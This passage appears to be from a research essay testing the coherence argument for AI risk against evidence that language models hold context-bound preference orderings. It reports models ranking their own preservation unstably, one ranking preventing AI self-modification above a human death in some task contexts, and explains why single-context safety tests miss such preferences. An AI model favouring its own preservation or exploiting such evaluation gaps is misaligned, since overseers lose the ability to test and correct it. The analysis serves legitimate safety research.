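Both weights can be positive if the merged ordering also ranks one lottery above another whenever at least one original ordering does and neither ranks them the other way.

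Suppose A has a utility of 10 in context 1 and 0 in context 2, B has 0 and 10, and C has 6 in both. With weights of 0.5 each, A and B each score 5 and C scores 6, so the merged agent chooses C, which neither ordering ranks first. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 7 and the agent chooses A. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so two models with the same pair of orderings could merge into agents with quite different goals.

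Harsanyi's second assumption, that the merged ordering is coherent, matters most for the risk argument. Because he assumed this, his theorem gives no reason to expect a merger. An agent that gives each ordering a veto can satisfy the other two assumptions and never merge them. The theorem also requires every ordering to use the same probabilities. Language models may not do this, because changing the task altered some of their answers to factual questions as well.

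*Why Not Subagents* supplies the missing incentive by arguing that a committee's members can expect to gain from a deal to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell note that the deal may fail if the members disagree about which trades are coming, though bets between them might solve this problem. A more basic obstacle for a language model is that a bargain requires some process that takes both orderings into account. A model writing a news article in one conversation has no contact with the same model writing a forum post in another.

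Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes how contextual values could consolidate without an explicit bargain. Reinforcement strengthens whatever processes led to a reward, which the theory calls shards. Each shard is active mainly in situations like those in which it was rewarded. A model rewarded for polite emails and for fast code might acquire a shard for each. Once the model can plan ahead, a shard may influence plans that reach well beyond its original situation. If two shards favor conflicting plans, the model has some reason to look for a plan that suits both. The result could come close to Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on chance details of training.

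Long tasks that cross contexts would add to the pressure. Suppose a model runs a shop, writes its advertisements and negotiates with its suppliers, and its reward depends on the year's profit. If it pays to swap A for B while negotiating and pays to swap back while advertising, its profit falls, and training discourages the pattern. But this pressure extends only to things that affect profit, so the model might still have conflicting rankings of outcomes such as its own shutdown.

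Context-bound orderings show little sign of merging so far. Trhlik and colleagues found that the task shaped the models' reasoning as well as their choices. Models writing news articles settled on a choice about halfway through their reasoning, while models writing video scripts or answering without a task did so only in the final third. More reasoning of this kind might only make a model more confident about what its current task calls for.

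The reasoning was short, though, and nobody asked the models to reconcile their answers from different tasks. Researchers could show a model its own conflicting choices, ask which it stands by, and check whether it sticks to that answer in both contexts.

### Counting the context as part of the outcome

A defender can also deny that the switching agent is incoherent. If "A while writing a news article" and "A while writing a forum post" are different outcomes, the agent can prefer A to B in the first context and B to A in the second without breaking any axiom. The trader hasn't exploited the agent either, just as an airline doesn't exploit a traveler who flies to Paris and back.

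Such a utility function is more informative than the twitching robot's. With 50 outcomes and five contexts, there are 250 finer-grained outcomes, each with its own utility. Each context has 1,225 pairs of outcomes, so the 250 utilities would have to fit choices in 6,125 pairs, and they could easily fail to. But they can't be used to predict choices in a sixth context, and step 3 is a claim about new situations. By saving step 2 this way, the defender removes what made it useful for step 3.

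The 250 finer outcomes make 31,125 pairs, and 25,000 of these compare outcomes in different contexts, such as A in a news article with B in a forum post. Trhlik and colleagues compared outcomes only within the same context, so most of the agent's preferences are also untested. The untested comparisons could matter for safety, because a model with firm preferences across contexts would have a reason to influence which context it was in.

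The defense is weaker still when two questions mean the same thing. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted, using two logically equivalent versions of the question. The models chose option B in 4.3 percent of answers to one version and 68.8 percent of answers to the other. To count these answers as coherent, we would have to assume the models care about the wording itself. More likely, many of them missed the equivalence, or wording about individual risk brought out different priorities than wording about cooperation. Random error around one ordering would not produce such a large shift by itself.

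### When a safety test doesn't carry over

Context-bound orderings help critics of the coherence argument, but they are not reassuring about safety. Trhlik and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested it only while it wrote news articles would have concluded that it put human life first.

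The same test reveals much less if a model's preference orderings are context-bound than if its inconsistencies are noise. Suppose a model gives an alarming answer 2 percent of the time. If the cause is random error that is equally likely in every context, asking 300 times in one context has a 99.8 percent chance of producing at least one alarming answer. Suppose instead that the model always gives the alarming answer in 2 percent of contexts and never in the rest. Asking 300 times in one randomly chosen context will then miss the problem 98 percent of the time, and asking once in each of 20 randomly chosen contexts will still miss it 67 percent of the time.

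This danger doesn't depend on maximization, so it is a different argument for AI risk. A model could behave well in every context its developers tried and do serious harm in one they hadn't thought of, without pursuing any goal beyond the task at hand. Testing in many contexts would help more against this danger than against a single-minded agent that hid its preferences from testers. There is also less reason to expect such a model to campaign for power over a long period, since its priorities might change with its next task.

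### Why the published trend fits both readings

Coherence within one context can rise while agreement between contexts falls. Suppose a weak model's answers match its ordering for the current context 75 percent of the time, and its orderings for two contexts agree on 95 percent of pairs. A stronger model's answers match 97 percent of the time, but its two orderings agree on only 80 percent of pairs. The rate of cycles within each context is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the match rate, so it falls from about 19 percent to 3 percent. A study confined to one context would report a large gain in coherence, even though the two orderings agree on fewer pairs.

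Researchers who compared contexts could also miss the change. If they compared a single answer from each context, they would see agreement rise from 61 to 77 percent, because the weak model's errors hide how similar its orderings are. They would see the fall from 95 to 80 percent only if they repeated each question many times and compared the majority choices.

Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions without any surrounding task, so the trends they found concern coherence within one framing. Results from the five models that Trhlik and colleagues studied allow a rough comparison of how steady preferences are within a context and how much they change between contexts. In the table below, the first measure comes from the experiment on countries and the other two from the experiment on 50 outcomes.

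| Model | Same choice after swapping the options | Outcome ranks that differ significantly between two contexts | Median ratio of highest to lowest exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 12% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 17% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 29% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 74% | 18% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 33% | 3.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the steadiest model within contexts and changed the most between them. It was steadier than Llama 3.1 8B in every context except the Reddit post. The other models followed no clear pattern, since Qwen3 30B was the least steady but had the second-largest share of changed ranks.

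Some of Claude's lead may come from the methods. Steady answers make shifts in rank easier to detect. They can also exaggerate changes in exchange rates, because if a model always makes the same choice, the size of the utility gap can't be estimated from its answers. Still, there is no sign in these results that the steadiest model is settling on one ordering for every context.

Both readings may be partly right. Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model may have one broad ordering with several finer ones inside it. The exchange rates also fit this picture, since they typically differed by a factor of about 1.55 between two contexts. The median factor of 2.47 compares the highest and lowest rates across five contexts. A defender of the risk argument can point to the shared ordering, which puts outcomes such as nuclear war near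 the bottom in every context. But the rankings were least stable for animals, human life and the model's own preservation, and step 4 depends on how a model ranks its own preservation against human interests.

The rise in coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported is about as likely on either reading, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The readings still have different consequences for each step of the risk argument:

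| Step | Noise reading | Context-bound orderings reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable agents stop making exploitable choices | Plausible, because random errors are cheap to reduce | Uncertain: switching contexts can be costly, but an agent could avoid the loss with a veto or a merger |
| 2. An observer can describe them as maximizing expected utility | Helps the risk view, if choices between gambles also fit | Helps the reply, unless the agent stays in one context, its orderings merge, or the context counts as part of the outcome |
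| 3. The utility concerns states of the world and guides actions across situations | Open, because steadier answers may not guide actions | Helps the reply, unless the orderings merge and the result guides actions |
| 4. Most such utilities favor gaining power and resisting correction | Depends on step 3, but tests in one context should carry over | Possible within some contexts, and tests in other contexts may miss it |
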